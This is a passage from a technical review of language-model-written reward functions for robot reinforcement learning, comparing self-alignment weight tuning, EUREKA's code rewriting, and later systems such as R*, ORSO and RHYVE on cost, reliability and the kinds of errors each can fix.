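| 3 | 37 | 10 | almost exactly 1 |

Under the reward, the model's answer has a probability of 1 in 120,000 when w = 1 and is practically certain when w = 3, so the fit increases the weight w.

Zeng and colleagues search for better weights with Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a standard method for exploring many combinations of numbers without testing them all. The sampler proposes a small random change to the weights and compares the probability of the rankings before and after. It accepts any change that raises the probability. If a change lowers it, the sampler accepts with a chance equal to the new probability divided by the old one. In the drawer example, moving w from 1 to 1.1 makes the ranking six times as probable, so the sampler accepts. It would accept a move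 from 1 to 0.9 17% of the time.

The curve is flat once w passes about 2. The comparison shows that w should be above 1.65, but weights of 3 and 30 fit it almost equally well. Zeng and Xu therefore limit how far each number may move in one update. They run the fit with four limits (1, 3, 5 and 10), keep the result that removes the most disagreement, and break ties in favour of the smallest change. For the drawer, a limit of 1 allows w to reach 2, which is enough to put pulling first.

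A single comparison also can't show which weight is at fault. Suppose the contact term has an adjustable weight c and the distance to the handle has an adjustable weight v. Pulling then earns more than holding if

20w > 30c + 3v

The inequality fails when all three weights are 1. Either raising w above 1.65 or lowering c below 0.57 makes it hold, but lowering c is riskier because the robot can't pull without touching the handle.

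This is one reason to include pairs on which the rankings already agree, as Zeng and Xu do to preserve what the reward gets right. For example, a pair might show the gripper touching the handle in one rollout and hovering a centimetre away in the other, with the drawer shut in both. Under the formula, the probability of ranking contact higher is nearly 1 at c = 1 and falls to 71% at c = 0, which makes the sampler less likely to remove the contact term. But the protection is weak, because the probability is still above 99% at c = 0.05.

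The formula also doesn't limit the overall scale of the reward. Doubling every weight leaves the best policy unchanged but doubles the difference between any two totals. If all the pairs are in the right order, scaling up the weights always improves the fit. The limits on each update slow this growth but don't remove its cause. In the one full run that Zeng and Xu print, all four numbers grew in magnitude.

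### When the rankings agree and the robot still fails

Early in training, the robot may fail every time. If the gripper never reaches the drawer handle, the language model and the reward both give the top rank to the attempt that came closest. Because the two rankings agree on every pair of attempts, they give no reason to change the reward's numbers, and the robot continues to fail.

For this case, Zeng and Xu use another prompt, which they call failure analysis. It asks the language model to identify the main obstacle in each attempt and the reward term related to it, then recommend new values. Zeng and colleagues keep only the direction of each recommended change, up or down, and use the search to set its size. The reason is the same as for asking for rankings, since the model may correctly identify that a term has too little weight without being able to give the right weight.

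A printed example suggests that this is wise. The task was to grasp and lift a cube, and in ten sampled attempts the robot never touched it. The model listed the distance to the cube, the missing contact and the low height as causes of failure, and counted each ten times. It recommended a distance weight of 2, a contact bonus of 10 and a height weight of 4. The defaults in the printed reward code are 1, 5 and 2, so if they were still in use, the model doubled all three.

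Doubling three terms together doesn't change the balance between them. It only halves the relative weight of the one term that the model didn't mention, a penalty of 10 for collisions. That penalty may have been the real problem. According to the prompt, attempts start with the gripper about 15 cm from the object, and all ten ended farther away, at 17 to 49 cm, as if the robot had learned to avoid the cube. But every line of the description reported no collision, which left little reason to suspect the penalty. The model's advice might have worked by making the penalty matter less, although the model didn't give that as a reason.

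### One run from start to finish

Zeng and Xu include a table of the reward weights from a complete run in which a simulated arm learned to push scissors to a target position. The reward has a reach term (minus the distance from gripper to scissors), a push term (minus the distance from scissors to goal), a bonus for keeping the scissors near the goal, and a collision penalty. The table omits four later updates that changed very little.

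| Version | How the numbers changed | Reach | Push | Bonus near goal | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT's first draft | 0.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 | −10.0 |
| 2 | Failure analysis | 10.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 | −10.0 |
| 3 | Rankings | 9.32 | 3.16 | 5.08 | −10.71 |
| 4 | Rankings | 2.05 | 12.72 | 8.01 | −14.11 |
| 5 | Rankings | 2.59 | 20.92 | 9.22 | −15.99 |
| 10 | Rankings | 2.48 | 21.05 | 9.31 | −15.98 |

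With the first draft of the reward, the arm stayed away from the scissors, which Zeng and Xu attributed to the risk of collisions. The reward's numbers fit this explanation. With a reach weight of 0.5, moving 15 cm closer adds 0.075 points per step, or less than 2 points over a 25-step attempt, while a single step in collision subtracts 10.

Failure analysis then raised the reach weight by 10, the largest change that the limits allow. The same approach could now earn up to 39 points, and the arm began to make contact. But because of the higher weight, it also learned to stay there, the same problem as holding the drawer handle.

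The model ranked attempts higher when they left the scissors nearer to the goal, so one update raised the push weight from 3.16 to 12.72 and lowered the reach weight from 9.32 to 2.05. The arm then started to push in the right direction, and after the next update it pushed farther. The weights hardly changed after that.

The printed ranking of five attempts uses the weights of version 3. Applying those weights to the final values gives a last-step reward of −0.62 for the attempt that the model ranked first, −0.68 for the second and −0.80 for the third, so these rewards already matched the model's ranking. The disagreement that led to the next large update must have come from earlier steps, which also count towards the total, or from other samples.

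### Results against unchanged rewards

Zeng and Xu compared the tuned reward with a sparse reward and with GPT's unchanged first draft. They trained with each reward five times per task, and the table gives the average number of steps to reach 100% success.

| Task | Sparse reward | First draft, unchanged | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touching an object | 98,000 (4 of 5 runs) | 93,200 | 24,600 |
| Grasping and lifting a cube | No run succeeded | 45,000 (3 of 5 runs) | 19,000 |
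| Pushing scissors to a target | Failed | Failed | Learned to push |

The averages leave out the runs that never reached 100%, which makes the sparse and unchanged rewards look better than they were. The tasks were also fairly easy. For example, the gripper closed automatically when it touched the cube, so the arm did not have to learn when to grasp.

Tuning happened only every 10,000 steps and stopped once the policy reached 100%, so an average touching run had time for two updates and an average lifting run for one. That so few changes were enough suggests that the first drafts were sound except for one or two bad numbers.

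One of those numbers is known for the touching task. GPT had set the force of a gentle touch at 1 to 5 newtons, so its reward gave the contact bonus only above 1 newton. The robot was touching the object more lightly than that, but the model classed these attempts as successful, and tuning lowered the threshold to 0.127 newtons.

The 2024 paper covers nine tasks in two simulators. Six come from ManiSkill2: picking up a cube, picking up a mug, inserting a peg, opening a cabinet drawer, opening a cabinet door, and pushing a chair. Zeng and colleagues compared the tuned rewards with the unchanged first drafts and expert rewards. They report that tuning brought performance close to that of the expert rewards on all six tasks, although they put the number at five in the figure caption.

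How much tuning could add depended on the task. With the unchanged reward, the robot picked up the cube 1% of the time, so almost any success on that task had to come from tuning. It opened the cabinet door 97% of the time, so tuning could do little there except speed up learning. For pushing the chair with the unchanged reward, the paper reports 60.59% success in its text but 69% in a table. One of these must be an error, but either figure leaves 30 to 40 percentage points to gain.

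Zeng and colleagues also tuned the zero-shot functions from *Text2Reward* for four of the tasks, so the method doesn't depend on their own prompt for writing the code. Before tuning, the *Text2Reward* function for the chair task had almost no success, so two one-pass functions for the same task could differ by 60 points or more in success rate.

Tuning is more likely to help on the cube task than on the chair task. The cube task seems to depend on getting the weights right, whereas the *Text2Reward* code for the chair task leaves out some necessary steps.

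*MLREF*, a more recent system, gives a rough idea of how much a separate tuning step contributes when the language model can also change the code. It builds rewards from a pool of reusable terms and fits their weights to training results. Ablation tests removed one part of the system at a time on three tasks involving a running "ant", a bottle cap and a stack of blocks. The full system did best, or nearly best, on every task. One version had no weight fitting, so the language model chose the terms and set the weights itself, with no evidence of how much each term had helped. This change lowered performance less on average than replacing the language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with the older GPT-4o. Removing the model's written reflections on the results caused the most consistent loss, lowering performance by 53% on average.

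The full *MLREF* system was also the only version in which the reward that looked best during the search remained the best in the final test on all three tasks. This matters to anyone who has to pick a single reward, though three tasks is a small sample.

### What different numbers can't repair

Tuning the weights can't add a term to the reward function. The drawer function that GPT-4 wrote for Zeng and colleagues doesn't measure the angle of the gripper. If two rollouts differ only in that angle, every choice of weights gives them the same total, and the modelled probability stays at 50%. The language model can't distinguish them either, because in Zeng and Xu's version the lines of text that it ranks contain only the quantities that the reward function uses. The rankings therefore can't show that the reward is missing a measurement it needs.

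The model also sets a range for each number, which can prevent tuning from correcting a mistake. For the scissors task, it gave the reach, push and near-goal weights a minimum of 0.1 and no maximum. Tuning can make one of these terms small compared with the others, but it can't remove the term or reverse its sign. Tuning within these limits would not have corrected *EUREKA*'s first reward function for turning an object, which rewarded a simulated hand for keeping its fingers away from the object.

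The sampler also can't change numbers inside the body of the function, like the 2 cm and 15 cm thresholds in the drawer function. In the scissors reward, the bonus near the goal starts at 5 cm, but the simulator's own success test requires 2.5 cm. When the model later ranked the attempts, it also used 5 cm as the standard for success, probably because the ranking prompt includes the reward function. As a result, neither the sampler nor the ranking could correct this number from the first draft.

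Sometimes one argument sets two values. The touching reward penalises the robot for pressing harder than a force threshold, and the same argument, initially 5, sets both the threshold and the size of the penalty. If tuning raises the threshold to 8 so that the robot may press harder, the penalty for exceeding it also rises to 8. Comparing rollouts cannot separate the two values, but a person could do so by adding another argument.

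The opposite problem occurs when several weights multiply the same quantity, as the alignment and approach weights do in GPT-4's drawer function. If these weights are a and b, the reward contains

−(a + b) · distance

and the rankings can determine only the sum. Weights of 1 and 1 fit exactly as well as 1.9 and 0.1. This does no harm to the policy, because the robot receives the same reward either way. It does make the weights misleading to read. An engineer who saw the alignment weight fall to 0.1 might conclude that alignment hardly matters for opening drawers, when the sampler had only drifted between equivalent answers.

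Reward terms that are similar but not identical cause a milder form of this problem. A gripper close to the handle is usually also touching it, so most rollouts provide little information about how to divide the reward between closeness and contact. The informative rollouts are those where the gripper is near the handle without touching it, and the policy will produce fewer of these as it improves.

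*PROF* (2025) avoids some of these limits by using rankings to choose between whole reward functions. It starts from expert demonstrations and makes worse copies by adding random noise to the recorded observations and actions. It then scores each reward function by how often that function gives the expert more reward than the noisy copies and other recorded attempts. A function with a missing term can therefore score lower than one that includes it. However, the method needs expert demonstrations, which Zeng and colleagues wanted to avoid.

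Another option is to learn a correction to the coded reward, as Cao and colleagues did with a neural network trained on comparisons, which can respond to quantities that the code ignores. *CoRe* (2026) combines rewards written by a language model with preferences from a vision-language model, and it warns that errors in either can carry over into the learned reward. A wrong preference can distort a flexible network more than a formula with four weights, so the rigidity of Zeng and colleagues' method also offers some protection.

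In the 2023 version, a person had to fix the first draft of the code by hand if it did not run, which Zeng and Xu list as a limitation.

### Judging an attempt by its last step

The language model is given a description of only the end of each rollout, while the reward is summed over every step. For many tasks this does little harm, since a robot that ends with the drawer open has usually done what the user wanted. But the description can't show whether the robot opened the drawer violently or gently, or whether a drawer that ended shut had been open halfway through the attempt.

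The mismatch can also push a weight in the wrong direction. Suppose one policy opens the drawer by 20 cm in the first 20 steps and holds it there, while another opens it slowly and evenly, reaching 22 cm at step 100. Both keep the gripper on the handle throughout. The slow policy has slightly better final values, and the model may rank it higher.

The fast policy earns a higher reward because its drawer is open for most of the attempt. Averaged over the 100 steps, the fast policy has 12 cm still to open and the slow one has 19 cm, so the slow policy's total is lower by 7w. The formula gives the model's ranking a probability of about 0.2% at w = 1 and 50% at w = 0, so the best fit is w = 0, which removes the drawer term. Fitting the earlier comparison required a larger w, although the policy that left the drawer farther open at the end ranked higher in both.

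Grouping similar attempts would often prevent this, if the model treated 20 and 22 cm as equally good. A simple remedy would be to show the model a few steps from each rollout, such as the start, middle and end, though this would make the prompts longer. One could also compare the final values with the reward of the final step alone, but the fit would then ignore everything before that step, including the approach to the handle.

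Vision-language models can now evaluate individual images from a rollout. *Large Reward Models* (2026) trains one on recordings of robots and of people handling objects so that it can estimate the robot's progress, detect whether the task is complete, and identify which of two moments is further along. A drawer that opens and slides shut again would register as progress followed by a loss of progress. The system uses these evaluations directly as rewards, so there are no weights in reward code to tune, but a tuning method could use the same evaluations to rank whole attempts.

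### A reward that changes during training

Because the policy continues training through every update, the robot learns under a series of different rewards. A description by Zeng, Mu and Shao of one run on picking up a cube shows how closely the weights follow what the robot can already do:

| Update | What the robot did | What the weights did |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Began to reach for the cube | The approach weight began to settle |
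| 12 | Grasped the cube and moved it to random places | The grasp weight rose more slowly, and the weights for reaching and staying at the goal rose faster |
| 23 | Rushed to the goal, dropped the cube and had to grasp it again | The goal weights slowed, and the grasp and approach weights rose again |
| 35 | Carried the cube close to the goal, though not exactly to it | The goal weights kept rising and settled a few updates later |

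This looks like a curriculum, in which a learner practises the early parts of a task before the later ones, though nobody designed the sequence. Zeng and Xu also compare it to a curriculum. When the robot can't yet reach the object, failure analysis strengthens the term for reaching. When it can reach the object but doesn't move it, the attempts differ mainly in where the object ends up, so the rankings strengthen the term for moving it.

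The final weights may then be a poor reward for training a new robot. In the scissors run, moving 15 cm closer to the scissors over a 25-step attempt at first earned up to 1.9 points, while a single step in collision lost 10, and the arm stayed away. After failure analysis, the same movement earned up to 39 points, the collision penalty was still 10, and the arm learned to make contact. With the final weights, the movement earns about 9 points and a step in collision loses 16. A new policy trained only on those weights would have more incentive to approach than under the first draft, but much less than under the reward the first arm had when it learned to reach. The large push weight would not help until the new arm had moved the scissors.

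Zeng and Xu's experiments show that tuning trains good policies, but not how much of the benefit comes from better final weights and how much from the order in which the weights changed. The experiments compare the changing reward only with the sparse reward and the first draft. To separate the two effects, someone would have to freeze the final weights and train a new policy from the beginning.

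Some later work, such as *Efficient Language-Instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution*, deliberately develops the reward and the policy together. This is enough for somebody who needs only one trained policy, and they can discard the reward afterwards. If they want to train a second robot with longer arms, or give the reward to another laboratory, they should keep the whole sequence of weights and expect to run the tuning again, because the timing of each change depended on how quickly the first robot learned.

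## What each kind of feedback costs and what it can fix

Self-alignment trains a single policy, while a full *EUREKA* search can train hundreds and discard nearly all of them. The extra training sometimes helps, because rewriting the reward code fixes mistakes that changing the reward's weights can't.

| | One-pass writing | Rewriting, as in *EUREKA* | Numerical tuning by self-alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
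| Model calls | One or two, plus any needed to fix code that crashes | Up to 400 reward functions, in 25 batches of 16 | A few to write the code, then one or two per update |
| Training runs | One, or none with a planner | Up to 400, plus five on the final reward | One, which continues through every update |
| Mistakes it can repair | None once training starts | Missing terms, wrong signs and wrong formulas, and weights by trial and error | Weights and thresholds that the code takes as arguments |
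| Mistakes it leaves | Anything that shows only in training | Anything that shows in neither the success measure nor the term values | Missing terms, and numbers written into the body of the code |
| What it needs from the environment | A list of what the code can measure | The code that defines the observations, a success measure, and a simulator fast enough for many runs | A list of measurements, their final values in each attempt, and a success rate |

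The 400 policies come from 16 functions × 5 rounds × 5 independent searches. This is an upper limit, because functions that crash aren't used for training. When Zeng and colleagues checked the version of GPT-4 available to them, an average of 11 functions in 16 ran, which would leave about 275 policies. A user can also run just one search, which takes 80 functions, since the other four only guard against an unlucky start. Chang and colleagues got useful rewards from as few as 20 functions, and CARD, which checks new code against saved rollouts, trains at most one policy for each of its three model calls. A laboratory with a single graphics card could do rewriting at that scale.

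Self-alignment takes more computation the more often the language model ranks attempts. Zeng and colleagues requested a ranking every 10,000 steps on the ManiSkill2 tasks, and their cube-picking test lasted 16 million steps, so one run could involve up to 1,600 rankings. Self-alignment also needs a success test, although the rankings don't use it. The system requests failure analysis only when the success rate is below a threshold (50% or 10%, depending on the learning algorithm), and it stops early once the rate is high enough.

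Rankings and failure analysis seem to repair different faults. In a chair-pushing test, the unchanged reward gave 69% success, rankings alone 74%, failure analysis alone 76%, and the two together 84%. The standard deviations are 10 to 16 points across five runs, so the order of these results is more believable than the size of the gaps between them. Zeng and colleagues also found that on longer tasks, failure analysis alone drastically changed the weights, after which performance stopped improving. Checking each change against the rankings presumably prevents some of this.

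The two methods also differ in whether the final reward is known to work for training a new policy from scratch. Ma and colleagues showed that each final *EUREKA* reward does by training five new policies on it. A reward from self-alignment may not work this way. Zeng and colleagues froze the final reward weights from a run on the cube task and trained a new policy on them alone, and they warn that such a policy may not perform as well as the one trained while the weights were changing.

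### A direct test on three tasks

Zeng and colleagues compared self-alignment with *EUREKA* on three IsaacGym tasks: opening a cabinet drawer with a Franka arm, pushing a double door open with two simulated hands, and opening scissors with two hands. GPT-4 wrote the rewards for both methods. Each method stopped at 100% success or after 50 rounds of feedback. The table gives token counts. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and providers charge for them.

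| Task | Method | Tokens | Rounds | Training epochs | Best success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | *EUREKA* | 64,698 | 3 | 240 | 100% |
| Drawer | Self-alignment | 15,633 | 7 | 700 | 100% |
| Door | *EUREKA* | 1,284,924 | 50 | 4,000 | 0% |
| Door | Self-alignment | 17,543 | 7 | 700 | 100% |
| Scissors | *EUREKA* | 1,338,778 | 50 | 4,000 | 0.24% |
| Scissors | Self-alignment | 130,969 | 50 | 5,000 | 94.54% |

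(An epoch is one cycle of collecting experience and updating the policy. The epoch column is worked out from the paper's settings, 100 epochs between updates for self-alignment and five for each *EUREKA* candidate, and it assumes that all 16 candidates run.)

The difference in tokens per round is reliable. *EUREKA* used about 22,000 to 27,000 tokens per round and self-alignment about 2,200 to 2,600, as expected given that *EUREKA* generates 16 complete functions per round and self-alignment generates a ranked list. The totals are less informative because most of *EUREKA*'s tokens were used in 50 failed rounds. At the same rate, a normal five-round search would use about 130,000 tokens, as many as self-alignment used on the scissors.

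The success rates are a much less reliable measure of *EUREKA*. The system trained each candidate for only five epochs before measuring its success, although Zeng and colleagues say that visible progress on these tasks often takes hundreds or thousands of epochs. Ma and colleagues had instead trained every candidate at the task's default settings.

Training this short adds noise, and it may also end before any policy has had time to succeed. All 16 candidates then score zero, and picking the best of them is close to picking at random. *EUREKA*'s prompt also calls for a complete rewrite when success stays near zero, so GPT-4 would discard good rewards as readily as bad ones, 50 times in a row. The search could hardly build on any of them.

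The drawer result is puzzling for the opposite reason. *EUREKA* reached 100% in three rounds, so a policy apparently learned to open the drawer in five epochs. Either this drawer is unusually easy to learn to open with the right reward, or not every run lasted five epochs.

The door task has another possible problem. Ma and colleagues print the benchmark's description of it, which is about closing an open door, and the success test beside it is the same as for the door-closing tasks. In the self-alignment prompt, however, the robot's task is to push the door outwards as far as possible. If *EUREKA* ran with its standard description, GPT-4 may have worked on the wrong task for 50 rounds.

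*EUREKA* shows its success rates for individual two-handed tasks only in a bar chart, without the numbers, which limits their use as a check. It reports that its rewards matched or beat the experts' on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks, and this door and the scissors are among the 20. The benchmark's description also calls pushing the door relatively simple. This evidence doesn't refute the zeros, because *EUREKA* could have failed completely on two of the 20 tasks, but it does suggest that the test's settings had a lot to do with them.

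The comparison still has some merit, because both methods used similar amounts of simulation. Over 50 rounds, *EUREKA* trained for about 4,000 epochs in total, divided among as many as 800 policies, while self-alignment trained a single policy for 5,000. The test therefore shows that a large search is useless when there is only enough simulation for one good training run. A fairer test would have used a small search, for example five rounds of four candidates with 250 epochs each, which also totals 5,000.

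### Tokens or simulation

The main reported advantage of self-alignment is that it uses fewer tokens, but for most robot tasks simulation probably costs more than tokens do. Ma and colleagues report that each *EUREKA* search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors, or at most 192 processor-hours. Each search also uses roughly 130,000 tokens. The two costs would be equal only if a million tokens cost as much as about 1,500 processor-hours.

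"Less than a day" could mean much less. If a search took only one hour on the eight processors, the break-even price would fall to about 62 processor-hours per million tokens, or more than $120 at an assumed $2 per processor-hour. That is still well above what providers usually charge.

Two changes since 2023 have raised the cost of model calls relative to training. Recent models often write long hidden reasoning, and using ten times as many tokens would lower the break-even price in the one-hour case to about $12 per million, a reasonable price for a strong model. Simulators have also become faster. In a grid world, or with a planner that needs no training, the model calls may well be the main expense.

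Self-alignment can also use many tokens if it asks for rankings too often. At about 2,500 tokens each, 1,600 rankings would take 4 million tokens, three times as many as *EUREKA*'s failed search on the scissors. The obvious fix is to rank less often, and the interval of 10,000 steps doesn't look carefully chosen.

Memory also matters for anyone without a cluster. According to Ma and colleagues, one training run takes at most 8 GB of graphics memory, so 16 candidates fit on four older V100 processors. The rounds must run one after another because each prompt depends on the previous results, so a five-round search takes as long as five training runs even with unlimited hardware.

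### Changing the structure and fitting the numbers

The first table suggests that the language model should change the structure of the reward and an optimisation algorithm should set its numbers. A good new term would then have a suitable weight before the search evaluated it.

R* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025) alternates between the two kinds of change. It keeps a population of reward functions and divides each one into modules, blocks of code that handle one aspect of the task. It makes new functions by having a language model rewrite an old one or by moving a module from one function into another (crossover).

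Crossover makes the weighting problem worse. Suppose one drawer reward has a good module for reaching the handle, with values between 0 and 1, and another has a good module for opening the drawer, with values in the thousands. A function that combines the two modules has the right structure, but the opening module outweighs the reaching module wherever both change. Somebody has to rescale them before the combination can be tested fairly.

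R* does this by fitting the numbers to comparisons, much as self-alignment does, but it needs fewer calls to the language model to get them. The model writes several critics instead of ranking attempts itself. Each critic is a short program that takes two segments of robot behaviour and returns the better one. The system runs the critics on many pairs of segments, keeps the labels that enough critics agree on, and adjusts the reward's numbers until the reward orders the segments the same way.

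Once the model has written the critics, each comparison takes almost no compute. A critic can also evaluate any part of a rollout, not just the final values that self-alignment uses.

According to the plain-language summary of R*, the system uses only labels on which at least three of five critics agree. This rule can reject a pair of segments only if critics are allowed to call a tie, because when every critic has to choose one of the two, at least three will always agree.

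Voting still improves the labels if the critics make different mistakes. With five independent critics that are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. Using only the pairs on which all five agree would raise this to nearly 99%, but would keep only 17% of the pairs. However, critics written by one model from one task description are unlikely to be independent. If the model wrongly ranks a firm grip above an open drawer, all five critics may repeat the error and agree on the wrong label.

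On eight tasks from IsaacGym and the two-handed benchmark, policies trained with R* learned faster and reached higher final success than those trained with *EUREKA*. Li and colleagues also report that the rewards surpass human-designed ones. R* differs from *EUREKA* in both the search and the fitting, so the comparison can't show how much each contributes. The fitting also doesn't remove the main computational burden, since the system still has to train policies to find out which structures work.

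Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, divides the work differently. The language model writes several versions of each reward term, and the system scores how much they differ:

U = 1 − max(textual similarity, semantic similarity)

Textual similarity compares the code as strings of characters, while semantic similarity compares its meaning as represented by a pre-trained model. If U is high, the language model writes alternatives for that term and the system keeps the most consistent one. Bayesian optimisation then sets the numbers. It estimates statistically how performance depends on a number, tries the most promising value, and updates the estimate with the result, so it suits problems where each trial takes a lot of resources. Mo found that about five trials gave a reasonable balance between quality and the resources used.

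| Reward | IsaacGym, normalised score | Two-handed tasks, success |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.00 | 10.4% |
| Human experts | 1.00 | 45.9% |
| *EUREKA* | 2.66 | 55.3% |
| *Text2Reward* | 2.78 | 56.9% |
| Chain of Uncertain Rewards | 5.62 | 65.6% |

Mo reports that scoring uncertainty achieved the same performance with 20% fewer training iterations, and that Bayesian optimisation converged 35% faster than having a language model choose the numbers. This comparison directly supports using an algorithm to set the numbers.

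The 5.62 is hard to explain. Ma and colleagues capped each task at 3 before averaging, and Mo evidently didn't. The drawer task usually inflates uncapped averages, but not by enough to explain this one if the baselines are those that Gao and colleagues measured. With those baselines, perfect success on the drawer would score about 13.7, and the other eight tasks would still need to average 4.6. Gao and colleagues' *RF-Agent* averaged 1.34 on its six tasks other than the drawer. Mo may have used different baselines. The ten-point gain on the two-handed tasks doesn't depend on this scale and is easier to believe.

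The method has two weak points. First, U measures whether the model writes the same thing each time, but a model can be consistently wrong. If it gives every term a weight of 1.0 in every version, U is low and the terms pass. Second, the system optimises each term separately before recombining them, but many faults exist only in the combination. In the earlier drawer example, the contact term was fine on its own, and the robot held on to the handle only because that term outweighed the one for opening. Mo's system does optimise the weights that combine the terms, and its success on this kind of task depends heavily on that step.

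*Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* describes URDP, the system whose failed rewards Yang and colleagues counted. URDP uses a similar signal to reduce the amount of simulation needed. The paper observes that language models answer more consistently when a task is well defined, and URDP skips candidate rewards that look redundant before training on them. It also chooses reward terms separately from their strengths because, the paper argues, searches run by a language model alone are poor at numerical optimisation.

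### A language model as the weight search

*ERFSL* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) still uses a language model to search for the reward weights, but gives it a much narrower task than *EUREKA* does. The system writes one reward term for each of the user's requirements and tests each term separately. In the paper's experiment, a single correction per term was enough to fix the code. Before training, the system calculates the typical size of each term and proposes five sets of weights that put the terms on a similar scale. After training on all five, it uses a second prompt to summarise the logs, and the model outputs which weights to raise, lower or adjust slightly in each set.

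To test the search, Xie and colleagues made the weight on energy use 500 times too large. The table gives the average number of rounds until the results met the user's requirements, over five repetitions:

| Starting weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o without log summaries | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen without advice on balancing the terms | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Energy weight 500 times too large | 5.2 | 6.4 | 8.6 |

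With the advice about balance, GPT-4o needed only 0.4 rounds on average, so its first set of weights was often good enough. Recovering from a factor of 500 in 5.2 rounds means dividing the weight by about 3.3 each time. GPT-4o mini took 8.6 rounds, which means roughly halving it each time.

These are sensible steps for an error of that size, and self-alignment would have more trouble correcting it. Zeng and colleagues' settings let a number change by at most 10 per update, so lowering a weight from 500 to 1 would take about 50 updates. They say these limits suit the range of values GPT-4 proposed in their experiments, and that they did no further tuning. Searching on a logarithmic scale would avoid the problem without a language model.

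A weight that is 500 times too large is also the easiest kind to diagnose, because the energy penalty dwarfs everything else in the log. Choosing between 1.5 and 1.8 on the drawer is a different kind of problem, which the experiment didn't test. Xie and colleagues used a single simulated benchmark with mobile units, and no robot had to grasp anything. Their *EUREKA*-style baseline took small random steps and tended to raise the other weights when it should have cut the energy penalty, but they built that baseline themselves. Each round also requires training with five sets of weights, so 5.2 rounds means 26 training runs.

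### Dividing training among the candidates

*EUREKA* trains every candidate for the same length of time, even those that are clearly failing after a tenth of it. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *ORSO*, treat the choice of which candidate to train as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler dividing a fixed number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. A language model writes a set of rewards, and each reward gets its own policy. The system then repeatedly picks one policy, trains it a little further under its own reward, and scores it on the real task. It finally returns the best policy and the reward that produced it.

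The difficulty is that, unlike slot machines, policies improve as they get more training. A system that always trains the current leader may settle on a reward that works quickly and then stalls. One that keeps switching evenly wastes most of its time. Zhang and colleagues analyse an algorithm that balances regret, which is how far a policy's scores have fallen short of the best possible. If a candidate's total regret after n turns is about d·√n, where d is larger for worse rewards, the algorithm divides the turns so that these totals stay equal:

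d₁·√n₁ = d₂·√n₂

A reward whose d is three times as large then gets a ninth as much training. With one good candidate (d = 1) and 15 poor ones (d = 3), the good one gets 37.5% of the training, six times its share under an equal split. In practice the saving is smaller, because the algorithm has to estimate the d values from the scores, which takes some training.

On six IsaacGym tasks, Zhang and colleagues found rewards that performed 56% better on average than those chosen by *EUREKA*-style selection with the same amount of simulation. They matched expert rewards with as little as an eighth of the computation. The tasks were balancing a pole, balancing a ball, two kinds of running, and turning objects with two different robot hands. The drawer task wasn't included, so it can't have inflated the average.

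*ORSO*'s sharpest guarantee assumes that the best reward leads in cumulative score from the first turn onwards. This excludes the paper's own motivating case, in which one reward looks best early and another overtakes it. *ORSO* also assumes that the set contains at least one nearly optimal reward. It reduces the computation needed for selection, but it can't repair a set in which every function lacks the same term. A rewriting system could use it within each round, however, and that would probably be the better use.

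*Efficient Language-Instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution* cuts a different part of the work, retraining the policy from scratch for each new reward. It develops the policy alongside the reward, so the policy doesn't have to relearn how to reach the handle each time, but a reward may get credit for what the policy learned from an earlier one.

### When a comparison can be trusted

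All these savings rely on judging rewards early, and early results can mislead. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies when a comparison between rewards becomes informative. The method saves a policy partway through training, makes one copy for each candidate reward, trains every copy for a short time, and scores them all on the real task. All the copies start from the same policy, so no candidate benefits from a luckier start, and differences in score come from the rewards and from chance during the short training.

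The number of training updates needed grows with M·K·L, where M is the number of times the method compares rewards during training, K is the number of rewards, and L is the number of updates in each short run. Comparing three rewards five times, with 50 updates per run, takes 750 updates, and comparing 16 rewards takes 4,000. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend the method only for small sets of rewards.

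On IsaacGym's cabinet task, comparisons of rewards were unreliable when they started from a weak policy. The winning reward changed between repetitions, or it was a dense reward suited to early training. Later in training, a reward closer to the actual task won consistently. A policy that never reaches the handle provides no evidence about which reward is better for opening drawers. For the same reason, training each candidate for five epochs gave *EUREKA* little useful information in the test against self-alignment.

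The best reward may also change during training, and Wu and colleagues tried switching from the beginners' reward to the later one. Each row is an average over eight runs, except that the paper doesn't state a unit for the length of the warm-up, which is presumably training updates:

| Training on the cabinet task | Peak success score | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Later reward from the start | 0.215 | 0.022 |
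| Later reward from the start, with extra training equal to the cost of the comparisons | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Beginners' reward for 50, then the later reward | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Beginners' reward for 100, then the later reward | 0.233 | 0.089 |

Extra training alone, without a special schedule, accounts for about 70% of the gain in peak score. It accounts for none of the gain in final score. Policies that switched at 50 kept far more of what they had learned through the end of training, though their final score was still poor. Switching at 100 lost most of the gain in peak score.

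In a further experiment, language models wrote the candidates, and the right schedule depended on the set of candidates. With a minimally filtered set, switching at 50 raised the peak from 0.211 to 0.639. With a lightly curated set, it rose only from 0.145 to 0.207. Wu and colleagues also used some runs to choose a schedule and tested it on others. For the curated set, this procedure selected the schedule without a switch, and the paper reports the resulting score as 0.298 in one table and 0.125 in another. Given this discrepancy and only five runs, the result is little evidence of whether the procedure selects good schedules.

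Switching whenever another reward seemed to be ahead did worse than never switching. Three simple rules of this kind peaked between 0.051 and 0.113, compared with 0.215 for the later reward alone. This suggests that changing a single policy's reward based on its latest scores is a risky way to save computation. It doesn't test *ORSO*, which keeps a separate policy for every reward. Self-alignment also changes the reward of a single policy, but in limited steps that it checks against rankings.

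Wu and colleagues also tried a cube-stacking task, but every method failed, so there was nothing to rank. More careful comparison can't help in that situation. Someone has to train the policy more or ask the language model for different rewards.

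## Who judges the robot's behaviour when people do not

Every method for improving a reward needs a way to decide which behaviour was better. *EUREKA* uses a success measure that people wrote beforehand, and self-alignment relies mostly on GPT-4's rankings. Despite their reputation, both methods work without people only once the search has started.

### What people still supply

Zeng and colleagues set out to learn rewards "in the absence of humans", and Ma and colleagues to automate trial and error "without human supervision". People still did a good deal of work for both systems:

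| | *EUREKA* | Self-alignment |
|---|---|---|
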